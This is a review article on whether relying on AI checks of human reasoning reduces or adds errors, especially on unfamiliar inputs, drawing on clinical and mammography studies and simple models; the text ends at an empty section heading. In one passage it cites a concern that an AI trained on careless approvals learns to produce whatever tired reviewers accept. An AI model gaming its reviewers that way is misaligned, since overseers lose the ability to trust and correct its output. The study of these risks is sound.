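# How relying on AI to check human reasoning affects error detection on unfamiliar inputs

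## What an AI check does and when it reduces errors

An AI check is an AI system's review of a person's reasoning or decision before it takes effect. The person works out a diagnosis, prescription, proof or essay, and the AI then looks for mistakes. The person still does the reasoning and decides what to do about a warning, which distinguishes a check from handing the work to a machine. Whether checks reduce errors depends on how good the AI is at finding them and on whether people work differently when they know their work will be checked.

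At a primary care clinic in Nairobi, Njeri, a clinical officer who sees patients on her own much as a nurse practitioner does, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri told reporters that on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home, and she credits a program that double-checks her work (Michigan Public, 2026). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program reads the clinician's notes in the background and shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice and red for a warning that she must acknowledge before going on.

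Suppose a clinician with such a program writes down a diagnosis. If the diagnosis is wrong and the program warns her, she has a chance to fix it. If the diagnosis is right and the program warns her anyway, the false alarm takes up her time and may lead her to drop a correct answer. If the program gives no warning, there is no harm when the diagnosis is right, and when it is wrong the patient is where he would have been without the program, provided that the clinician looked as hard as she would have alone. Much of the dispute about AI checking is over whether people do look as hard when they have the program.

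### Final check and first adviser

In first-opinion order, the person sees the AI's answer before forming a view, then accepts or rejects it. In second-opinion order, the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. An AI check is a type of second opinion, but it often produces no output.

In most experiments, the AI gives its answer before the person does. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 studies of AI-assisted decisions and counted 131 distinct sequences of interaction. The AI's answer came first in 67 of them and the person's in 28; in healthcare the counts were 14 and 4. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (Woolley, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found the AI-first arrangement in 13 of 15 trials, but the trials were chosen for variety, so the figure doesn't show how common the arrangement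 is. It also found that registry records often leave the order of events unclear.

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) surveys earlier experiments and reports that people who see the AI's answer first decide faster and feel more confident, while people who answer first rely less on wrong recommendations. One of those experiments found no significant difference in accuracy between the two orders, but people who answered first were 65% more likely to revise their answer.

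Evidence from studies where AI advises first should be applied to final checks with care. An AI answer that arrives first can anchor the person's thinking, which a final check cannot do because the person has already answered. But a final check can still do harm, because someone who expects it may prepare their answer less carefully, and experiments where the AI advises first cannot measure this effect. Evidence on how people respond to a wrong output once they see it probably transfers fairly well.

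The boundary is also less firm in practice than in design. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. Readers were supposed to examine the films before looking at the marks. The researchers pointed out that nothing in the set-up enforced this order, and that readers might start looking at films and marks together, perhaps without noticing.

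### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own search and judgement. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it leads to both omission and commission errors when decision aids are imperfect. An omission error occurs when a person fails to notice a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error occurs when a person follows a system's wrong output. The review also found that complacency, the related failure to monitor a system closely, affects experts as well as novices and does not go away with simple practice.

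Both errors appeared in a prescribing experiment that resembled a real check. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students nine patient scenarios each, with a list of medicines to prescribe. One medicine on every list was clearly unsafe for that patient. In some scenarios, the software flagged the unsafe medicine as soon as the student entered it. In others, it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one. In the rest, the software did no checking.

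Students missed the unsafe medicine in 49% of scenarios without software and in 8% with correct alerts. When the alert failed, they missed it in 78%. Only the increase from 49% to 78% counts as omission errors, because students already missed about half without software. Students also made commission errors, leaving out the safe medicine in 64% of scenarios where the software wrongly flagged it, compared with 7% without software. They made these errors even though the researchers had told them the alerts were occasionally wrong and had given them easy access to a drug reference.

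Two features of the design limit the conclusions it supports. The students were entering someone else's list rather than reviewing their own plan. Every failed alert also came with a false alarm in the same scenario, so some students may have assumed that the software had already found the only mistake. The 78% is therefore probably somewhat higher than it would have been without the false alarms.

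*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several ways omission errors can happen. Some of them don't require the user to trust the machine, so "over-reliance" can be a misleading word for the problem. A user who has to clear many false alarms may run out of time to finish searching. A user who has learned, correctly, that an unmarked image usually contains nothing may search it less. A radiologist who sees a mildly suspicious feature, and who alone would have called the patient back to be safe, may decide not to because no mark appears beside it.

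### Unfamiliar to the person, unfamiliar to the AI

An input is unfamiliar to a person when it is unlike the cases they have practised on, and unfamiliar to an AI when it is unlike the AI's training data. An input can be unfamiliar to the person, the AI, both or neither, and a check's ability to catch errors differs considerably across these four cases.

A common infection with ordinary symptoms is familiar to both the clinician and the AI, so the clinician makes few errors and the AI catches most of them. A check helps most when the AI's training data cover a condition well but the clinician has never seen it, as may happen with a rare inherited disease.

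The reverse combination, in which the input is familiar to the person but not to the AI, gets less attention. A clinician may know how a disease presents in her district and how her colleagues write their notes, while the software's training data included little of either. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues raise this concern about language models in poorer countries in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, since most of the training data come from high-income health systems. The clinician would have done well alone, so the check adds little, and if she becomes less careful because of it, it does little to make up for the errors she misses. Finally, a new pathogen may be unfamiliar to both the clinician and the software, and then neither is well placed to catch the other's mistakes.

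Inputs unfamiliar to the AI matter more because the software can process them without any recognisable warning. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable system that predicts a low risk of cancer with full confidence from an input outside its training, leading a busy clinician to stop considering alternatives. Poor performance can also go unnoticed for a long time. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a commercial sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals had installed before anyone independently evaluated it. When researchers evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Clinicians could not see this rate from the bedside because they see alerts one patient at a time.

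### The arithmetic of errors left over

Four quantities determine how many errors survive an AI check:

- *m* is the person's miss rate working alone, meaning the share of errors that the person fails to catch.
- *m′* (read "m prime") is the person's miss rate when he or she expects a check, before counting any help from warnings.
- *c* is the chance that the AI misses an error that the person has missed.
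- *a* is the share of correct warnings that the person acts on.

Of all the errors present, a share *m′* gets past the person. The AI flags a fraction 1 − *c* of these, and the person acts on a fraction *a* of the flags, so the check rescues a fraction *a*(1 − *c*) of what the person missed. The share of errors left over is

*m′* × (1 − *a*(1 − *c*)),

and the check helps when this is below *m*.

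Suppose a person misses 20% of errors when working alone and 35% when expecting an AI check, and acts on 70% of the AI's correct warnings. Suppose also that the AI misses 10% of the errors the person missed if the inputs are familiar to it, and 60% if they are unfamiliar. These numbers are hypothetical.

| Errors left over (20% with no check) | Person searches as carefully as before (*m′* = 0.20) | Person searches less carefully (*m′* = 0.35) |
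|---|---|---|
| Input familiar to the AI (*c* = 0.10) | about 7% | about 13% |
| Input unfamiliar to the AI (*c* = 0.60) | about 14% | about 25% |

On familiar inputs, the check reduces the share of errors that remain from 20% to 13%, even though the person searches less carefully. On unfamiliar inputs, 25% remain, which is worse than with no check. The AI's weakness alone does not cause this, because the same AI would have brought the figure down to 14% if the person had searched as carefully as before. A check can increase misses only if *m′* is above *m*.

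Rearranging the formula shows that the check helps when *a*(1 − *c*) is greater than 1 − *m*/*m′*. The share of missed errors that are corrected because of the check has to exceed the share that the person missed only because they expected the check. In the example, the second share is 0.15/0.35, or about 43%, and the check stops helping once *c* passes roughly 0.39. A check can also fail to help if the person ignores its warnings. If the person acted on only 40% of correct warnings, 22% of errors would remain even on inputs familiar to the AI.

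An average can hide these differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If one input in ten is unfamiliar to the AI, and errors are equally common in both groups, about 14% of errors remain overall. A trial would correctly report a clear improvement over 20%, even though patients in the unfamiliar tenth were worse off than before. Alberdi and colleagues similarly point out that alerting tools can reduce misses on common cases but add some on rare, difficult ones. They note that total harm can rise if the rare cases also have the most serious consequences.

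#### Where the quantities come from

An AI's published miss rate can differ from *c*, because *c* is its miss rate on the errors that the person has already missed, and these may be hard for the AI as well. Strigini and colleagues expressed this in a precursor to the formula above. The chance that reader and machine both miss a cancer equals the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both. Suppose a reader misses 20% of cancers and a machine misses 10%. If their failures were independent, both would miss 2%. If shared difficulty raises that to 6%, then *c* is 0.06/0.20, or 30%, three times the machine's published rate. A negative covariance would push *c* below 10%, and even a mediocre machine could then be very useful to the reader.

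They also warned against assuming that a reader's miss rate without the tool (*m*) stays the same with it (*m′*). *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a more recent model with a similar structure, in which the benefit of AI help is the value of the new information minus a penalty for using that information badly. In that model, when the person's information and the AI's overlap heavily, the penalty is so large that AI assistance is never the best arrangement.

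Some evidence on *a* comes from practice. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the Kenyan clinics, and clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts judged about 92% of the alerts safe and appropriate. If clinicians treated these sound alerts much like the rest, *a* is between about 0.2 and 0.77, depending on how much partial compliance counts.

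The prescribing experiment gives rough values for all three quantities. The students missed 49% of errors on their own (*m* = 0.49) and 78% when the alert failed (*m′* = 0.78). They missed 8% when the alert was correct, which implies that *a* was about 0.89. On those figures, the check would reduce misses if the software missed fewer than about 59% of the errors that the students missed. That threshold is lenient, and the true threshold is probably higher, because the accompanying false alarms are likely to have inflated the 78%.

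The formula includes only misses. False alarms also take up time and lead people to abandon correct decisions, and a system that flagged everything would have a *c* of zero but be useless. The standard remedy is to use signal detection measures, which track hits and false alarms together. The formula also treats *m′* as a single number, although *m′* combines at least two effects: people search less beforehand, and they drop their doubts when no warning comes.

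### Three things that "dependence" can mean

The claim that AI makes its users dependent can mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

*Deferring in the moment* means seeing the AI's output on a particular case and accepting it over one's own judgement. This is over-reliance when the output is wrong, and it can happen to someone who has searched with full care and whose skills are intact.

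*Effort withdrawal* means searching one's own work less carefully because a later check is expected. It raises *m′* but does not change *m*, so it should vanish when the person knows that no check will follow. It can be a rational choice rather than a bias. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker who can hand a task to an AI and then chooses how much effort to spend verifying the result. Here the person checks the AI rather than the reverse, but the trade-off between effort and risk is the same. Some workers in the model verify less than their employer would want, which leaves the employer worse off than without AI even though nobody has reasoned incorrectly. In the model, this loss can occur only when the worker's costs and benefits differ from the employer's.

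*Losing ability* means that unaided performance gets worse, so *m* rises. Deskilling, the lasting form of this loss, can make a check look better than it is. If years of checking had raised a clinician's *m* from 0.20 to 0.30, a check that left 25% of errors would look like an improvement on her present unaided performance, even though she used to do better without it.

Cognitive dependence is the claim that using AI has left a person less able, or lastingly less willing, to reason without it. These two effects are hard to tell apart from a test score. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some participants use an AI assistant on fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the larger of their two fraction experiments, those participants solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people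 who never had the assistant. They also skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but that gap could be chance. Skipping carried no penalty, so it measures willingness more than skill. A quarter of an hour is too short for an adult to forget how fractions work, but long enough to lose some practice and perhaps some patience. The assistant also supplied answers, which an AI check does not do.

### Where the three positions disagree

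One view is that AI checking makes people worse at detecting errors themselves, so more errors get through where the AI is least able to catch them. A second is that AI checking reduces errors overall, because it prevents more errors than it adds through false alarms and less careful human checking. A third is that people can reasonably rely on the AI to the extent that it is accurate, so searching less for errors is a mistake only where the AI performs poorly.

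All three positions are compatible with the formula but differ over the values to put in it. The gap between *m* and *m′* depends on whether people search less carefully when an AI will check. The share of wrong warnings that people obey matters as well as *a*, because a high *a* helps little if people cannot overrule an AI that is wrong. The size of *c* depends on whether the AI's mistakes are independent of the person's. It is likely to be highest on inputs unfamiliar to the AI, so it matters a good deal whether people notice the unfamiliarity, since those who do could go back to searching with full care. The third position also requires calibration, meaning a match between how confident people are and how often they are right, because people cannot fit their reliance to an accuracy they misjudge. *m* is a fixed baseline only if people's unaided ability does not decline after they have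 worked with AI for a while.

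## The case that AI checking weakens people's own error detection

The view that AI checking makes people worse at finding errors grew out of research on factories and cockpits. Proponents argue that people who work beside a reliable machine gradually stop looking for problems and eventually lose some of their ability to find them.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

By the early 1980s, computers had taken over much of the routine control of industrial plants. Operators stayed in the control room to watch the computers and step in when something went wrong. Designers had automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left operators the rest, including the rare and difficult cases. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this arrangement made operators less able to handle those cases, because they no longer did the routine work that had maintained their skills.

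An operator who has only watched a process for a long time loses the fine timing of manual control and may make the process unstable when taking over. People find knowledge harder to recall when they seldom use it, and they develop it only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching cannot replace practice. Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the skills of the operators of her day, who had learned by running plants by hand. She also pointed out that operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

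Even highly motivated people cannot watch a machine's display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Bainbridge added that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether those decisions are right.

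Bainbridge's operators had stopped controlling the process, whereas a clinician who uses an AI checker still practises diagnosis. She may, however, get less practice at looking for mistakes in her own reasoning. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to generative AI and describes workers who move from producing content to evaluating what the AI has produced. People who use AI to check their work instead keep producing it and hand over part of the evaluation. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies to AI checking only to the extent that finding errors is a separate skill, which people can lose while they keep doing the rest of the job.

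### Complacency as a product of attention

Attention can lapse within a single shift, whereas skills fade slowly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, traces both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Giving less attention to whatever the machine handles well is usually sensible, but it goes wrong when the machine fails. This may be why experts become complacent too, since they also have to neglect something when they have several urgent tasks.

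*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions and missed some of them. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constantly low or constantly high in some conditions, and switched between low and high every ten minutes in others.

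After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was the only task, this difference disappeared and people caught failures very efficiently.

The experiment suggests that people relax when automation behaves predictably, which doesn't mean that they relax more as it improves. It also suggests that an AI check is riskier for a busy clinician than for a mathematician who has time to reread a proof. Twenty minutes is too short for people to lose a skill, so the result concerns attention rather than ability.

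### The argument step by step

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, put the modern version in four words: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They are writing about people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human involvement. These users have to approve so many actions that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and her co-authors also cite research linking sustained AI use to weaker skills and reduced vigilance. Applied to AI checks, the argument runs as follows:

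1. A check that is usually right makes a careful search of one's own work feel wasted, so the person searches less.
2. When the check gives no warning, the person reads its silence as approval and drops doubts that she would otherwise have followed up.
3. Because she searches less and resolves fewer doubts herself, she gets less practice at finding errors. Her skill declines or, if she is a beginner, never fully develops.
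4. The errors that the check still misses cluster on inputs unfamiliar to the AI. Some of these are unfamiliar to her as well, and she is now less prepared for them than she would have been without the check.

Each of the four steps is an empirical claim, and the evidence could support some but not others. In the formula for errors left over, searching less and dropping doubts raise *m′* (her miss rate when she expects a check), and losing skill raises *m* (her miss rate alone). The last step is that these increases do the most harm where *c*, the AI's miss rate on what she missed, is highest.

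People plausibly search less for errors when they expect a check to follow, but someone who would be blamed for a mistake, or who enjoys getting things right, might search just as hard. Researchers can test this by telling only some participants that a check will follow and counting the errors each group finds beforehand.

When an AI checker flags nothing, a person can reasonably become more confident in their judgment, but how much more depends on how often the AI misses errors. Suppose a clinician thinks there is a 10% chance that her diagnosis is wrong, and that the AI gives no false alarms. If the AI misses 10% of such errors, the absence of a flag should lower her estimate to about 1%. If it misses 60%, as it might on an unfamiliar input, her estimate should fall only to about 6%. Because her screen looks the same in both cases, she could mistakenly lower her estimate to 1% in the second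 case too.

When an AI checker gives no warning, the user may also assume that it checked for more than it did. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when told to look for one thing, don't report other safety hazards that they otherwise would. A program set up to check doses might fail to flag an allergy, and the prescriber might conclude that it had found no problem of any kind.

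It is harder to establish that AI checks reduce practice than that other uses of AI do. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI assistance displaces the practice through which people build lasting competence, and doctors' unaided detection rate in colonoscopy fell after AI assistance was introduced, but in both cases the AI helped during the work instead of reviewing it afterwards. A check might even improve a person's skill. Bainbridge held that knowledge grows through feedback, and a correct warning alerts a clinician to a mistake she might otherwise never have heard about. Whether her skill rises or falls probably depends on whether she works out what went wrong or simply accepts the correction. Testing this requires measuring unaided performance over months in people who have worked with and without a check.

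The last step of the argument requires both that the AI's misses cluster in unfamiliar cases and that the person is less prepared to catch them. Scoring the AI alone on familiar and unfamiliar cases would test the first claim. The second is harder to show because it depends on whether searching for errors in routine cases would have prepared the person for unusual ones. Bainbridge gave some reason for caution about this when she noted that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault and recommended training operators in general problem-solving strategies instead of specific responses.

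Some people who hold this view think the steps reinforce one another. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people who lose skill and motivation may also become worse at judging how far to trust the AI. Mitchell and her co-authors describe a possible training loop in which developers treat careless approvals as signs of success and the AI learns to produce whatever tired reviewers accept.

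### Why a better checker can make the last step worse

Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. A checker that fails once a year, unlike one that fails every week, neither keeps its users alert nor gives them practice.

A 2014 meta-analysis discussed by Jamieson and Skraaning found a related trade-off across 18 experiments that compared how much of a task was automated. More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked (an average rank correlation of +0.51) and worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). The loss was much steeper in the six experiments where the added automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. This suggests that an AI check that only points to a possible problem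 is less risky than one that also proposes a new diagnosis.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. The automation in the meta-analysis also failed completely, so operators had to take the task back. When an AI check misses an error, people get no sign that they need to step in.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, built a mathematical model of the problem. In the model, an organisation's ability to tell flawed work from sound work depends on three sources of evidence, whose strengths add up:

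*d′*² = baseline + staff skill + checker

*d′* ("d prime") is a standard measure of how well someone can tell apart two kinds of case. The baseline, what people can detect without specific training, is 0.25. The weakest checker in the model contributes 2.25 and the strongest 16. Staff skill is 5.12 when the organisation keeps staff fully in practice and 0.48 when it ends routine practice. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

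Under these values, practice looks more wasteful as the checker improves. With the weakest checker, fully practised staff detect about 87% of errors, and staff without routine practice would detect about 53%. With the strongest checker, the figures are 99.9% and 99.3%. Practice raises detection by 34 percentage points in the first case and about half a point in the second, so an organisation with an excellent checker saves money by dropping practice. If the checker then stops working, however, its staff will miss more errors than they would have if they had kept practising.

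| Checker in Gan and Gan's model | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with checker working | Errors detected when checker is first lost | Errors detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results are simulated and depend on the numbers that Gan and Gan chose, but the model doesn't assume that anyone is careless. Its managers foresee the loss of skill and bear the full cost of every undetected error, yet they still let practice lapse because that is cheaper on average.

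The model only partly supports the case against AI checking. Averaged over a long period in which the checker is sometimes interrupted, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. During interruptions, however, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. People's own error detection gets much worse with a stronger checker, as critics predict, but fewer errors are missed overall. The average would be less favourable to the strongest checker if errors were more common during interruptions, for instance because a software change both introduced mistakes and disabled the checker.

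Detection also recovers quickly in the model because the organisation knows the checker is gone and starts rebuilding skill at once. If a checker fails silently on unfamiliar inputs, detection could stay low until someone notices. Even a prompt response can come too late if training is slow. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. Staff would need to start with about 1.37 times the minimum required skill to avoid falling below it.

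Measurement cannot settle how much weight to give these rare failures. An organisation that wants to minimise expected losses may reasonably accept that its staff detect few errors without the checker, but it may not if it wants to guarantee a minimum level of detection. In the model, guaranteeing that staff could always detect at least half of errors without the checker raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the strongest checker.

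### Books, calculators and colleagues

The main objection is that people have relied on books, calculators and colleagues for generations without becoming helpless. Mitchell and her co-authors consider a version of it, in which users adapt to AI agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. This reply applies only partly to AI checks, because a warning is much like a search result that the person can evaluate, but she has nothing to evaluate when the AI raises no warning.

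Ibrahim and colleagues answer the calculator comparison more directly. They accept that calculators may have slowed people's mental arithmetic, but say this matters little because calculators are highly reliable, the lost skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. They argue that language models lack that reliability across the many areas where people use them, and could weaken broad abilities such as critical reasoning, which people need in order to judge the AI's output. On this account, the calculator example shows that people can lose some skills without much harm, but it doesn't show that reliance is harmless in general.

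The part of this reply that rests on reliability weakens as models improve, but another difference between AI and older aids may last longer. In Wharton's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Steven Shaw points out that a human expert has expertise in only one domain, whereas AI answers confidently in all of them and rarely indicates that a subject is outside its area. A cardiologist asked about a rash will usually suggest a dermatologist, and a calculator cannot answer the question. Shaw's co-author Gideon Nave contrasts using a calculator with "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's decision as her own without realising it.

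A checker would be much less dangerous if it reliably flagged the cases it was poorly equipped to judge. The Kenyan clinics' program uses three colours, but none of them flags such cases.

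## The case that AI checking catches more errors than it costs

Defenders of AI checking can accept that people search less carefully when they expect a check. They argue that a good check catches enough errors to make up for it. Take the hypothetical clinician from the earlier example, who misses 20% of errors alone and acts on 70% of correct warnings. On inputs familiar to the AI, her own miss rate could rise to 54% before she did worse with the check than without it. On inputs unfamiliar to the AI, it could rise to only 28%.

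### Why a second reader helps

Sánchez notes that people miss more when they are tired, interrupted or busy. Software, by contrast, gives the same output for the same input at any hour. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Njeri's team in Nairobi may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

An AI check could also prevent a lot of harm even if it didn't work for rare diseases. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States, and that fifteen conditions account for more than half of this harm. An AI's training data probably cover most of those conditions well, although a common disease can present unusually.

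In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), because one misses too many cancers. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, measured how many more cancers each extra reader finds. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 German women without seeing the AI's output, and the AI analysed the same images separately. The two radiologists and the AI together found 115 cancers. An average radiologist found about 76% of these and a pair found 91%, while one radiologist plus the AI would have found 97%. The true percentages are lower, because the 115 excludes cancers that all three readers missed, and nobody knows how many there were.

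The AI found ten cancers that both radiologists had missed. To find them, the clinic had to discuss 861 more cases at its review meetings and ask 149 more women to return for tests.

### Cancers found after a radiologist called the scan normal

The German PRAIM study tested something closer to a final check. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan, and each could use their ordinary software or an AI-supported viewer. If a radiologist using the viewer called a scan normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, the viewer marked the suspicious area and displayed a prompt to reconsider.

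At least one radiologist used the viewer for 260,739 of the women. The alerts in this group led to the following results:

| Stage | Number of scans |
|---|---|
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alert appeared, because the radiologist had called the scan normal | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman returned for further tests | 541 |
| Tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

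About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, and these 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed them. That claim may be slightly too strong, since the other radiologist could have spotted some. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and learning how many of those women had cancer takes two to three years of follow-up.

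After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for radiologists without it, an increase of 17.6%. The 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) was 5.7% to 30.8%. The share of women who had to return for tests was about the same with and without AI.

The adjustment matters because radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan. Some preferred the AI viewer for scans the AI had tagged as normal and their usual software for the rest, perhaps partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom feature. The comparison group therefore contained more suspicious scans. The researchers reweighted the data so that the two groups matched on the AI's rating and on which radiologists had read the scan. When they tested this method on a comparison where AI should have made no difference, they found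 almost none. But reweighting cannot correct for differences the researchers did not measure. Several of the researchers also work for Vara, which makes the AI software.

AI may also have made radiologists in PRAIM less careful. The viewer tagged 59% of scans as normal before anyone read them, so it advised radiologists as well as checking their work. Among scans tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 with the viewer and 25 in 107,164 without it, or about 13 and 23 per 100,000. The lower rate is consistent with radiologists looking less closely at scans the AI had cleared. But the numbers are small, and radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these scans for discussion, which suggests that they were still looking for problems. If carelessness explained the whole difference, radiologists in the AI group would have missed about 16 cancers because of it, compared with the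 204 they found after alerts.

### Whether more detections mean fewer misses

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not always mean missing fewer dangerous ones. Much of the increase in PRAIM came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance.

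Counting interval cancers is a better test of whether screening misses fewer cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screening rounds, after a scan on which nobody reported a problem. Some grew after the scan, but others were already visible on it.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI and measured both detections and interval cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Radiologists in the AI group could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the AI's marks only after reading the scan. They therefore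 received AI advice both before and after their reading, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

Among about 106,000 women, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. False positives were almost equal, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. They kept false positives down partly by overriding the software. They were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 39% of them.

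*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This met the study's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on this measure. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference could be chance.

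Screening found 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group. Most of this gain comes from extra cancers found at screening rather than from fewer misses. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a drop of only about 11, compared with 76 extra detections. Most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed unnoticed for at least two years. Finding them early may save lives if they would eventually have become dangerous, but may lead to unnecessary treatment if not.

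MASAI still supports the case for AI checking, because most women in the AI group had their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two. One radiologist with AI did at least as well as two without it. An expert panel concluded in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) that the results confirm a role for AI in future screening. But the trial used one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, and only 16 radiologists took part, most of them highly experienced.

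Results also vary with how a clinic uses the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In one, AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection rose by about 4%, which could be due to chance. In the other, AI supported a radiologist working alone and detection rose by 13.8%. The review advises against averaging the three results, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

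### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

A check in primary care has to handle whatever patients bring in, rather than one disease as in a mammogram check. AI Consult, the program with green, yellow and red signals that Njeri uses, reviews the whole visit. In the 2025 study, Penda Health, which runs the clinics, gave the program to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits and had 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the program, rate the records of a sample.

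Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The program prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the unassisted clinicians made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 57%, which means that many errors remained even with the check.

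The physicians rated written records, which may have exaggerated the benefit. Clinicians with the program wrote longer notes, and the physicians may have judged care to be better when more of it was recorded. They also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. OpenAI, whose model the program used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

#### The falling share of red alerts

Among clinicians who could see the program's output, the share of visits in which the AI's first output on at least one part of the visit was a red alert fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% by the end. The program also ran for the other clinicians without showing them its output, and their share stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues concluded that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the program warned them.

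The share of visits starting with a red alert did not rise, as would be expected if clinicians had relied on the program to catch their mistakes. This is evidence that checking does not make people careless.

Red alerts may have fallen for other reasons. Some were about missing information, such as vital signs, so clinicians may partly have learned to complete their notes in the way the program required. That cannot be the whole explanation if the alerts were sound, because red alerts about treatment also fell, by 10 to 15 percentage points. Managers were also coaching the clinicians who had the program, and the coaching may have taught them as much as the alerts did. The measure also counts only problems that the AI can recognise, so clinicians could have become less careful about everything else without changing the share of red alerts.

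The study also did not test the clinicians with the program switched off, so it does not show how they would have performed alone. It shows that while they expected a check, they made fewer mistakes of the kind the AI could detect. Researchers did measure doctors' unaided detection in colonoscopy, and it fell after the doctors were exposed to AI.

#### What the program left uncorrected

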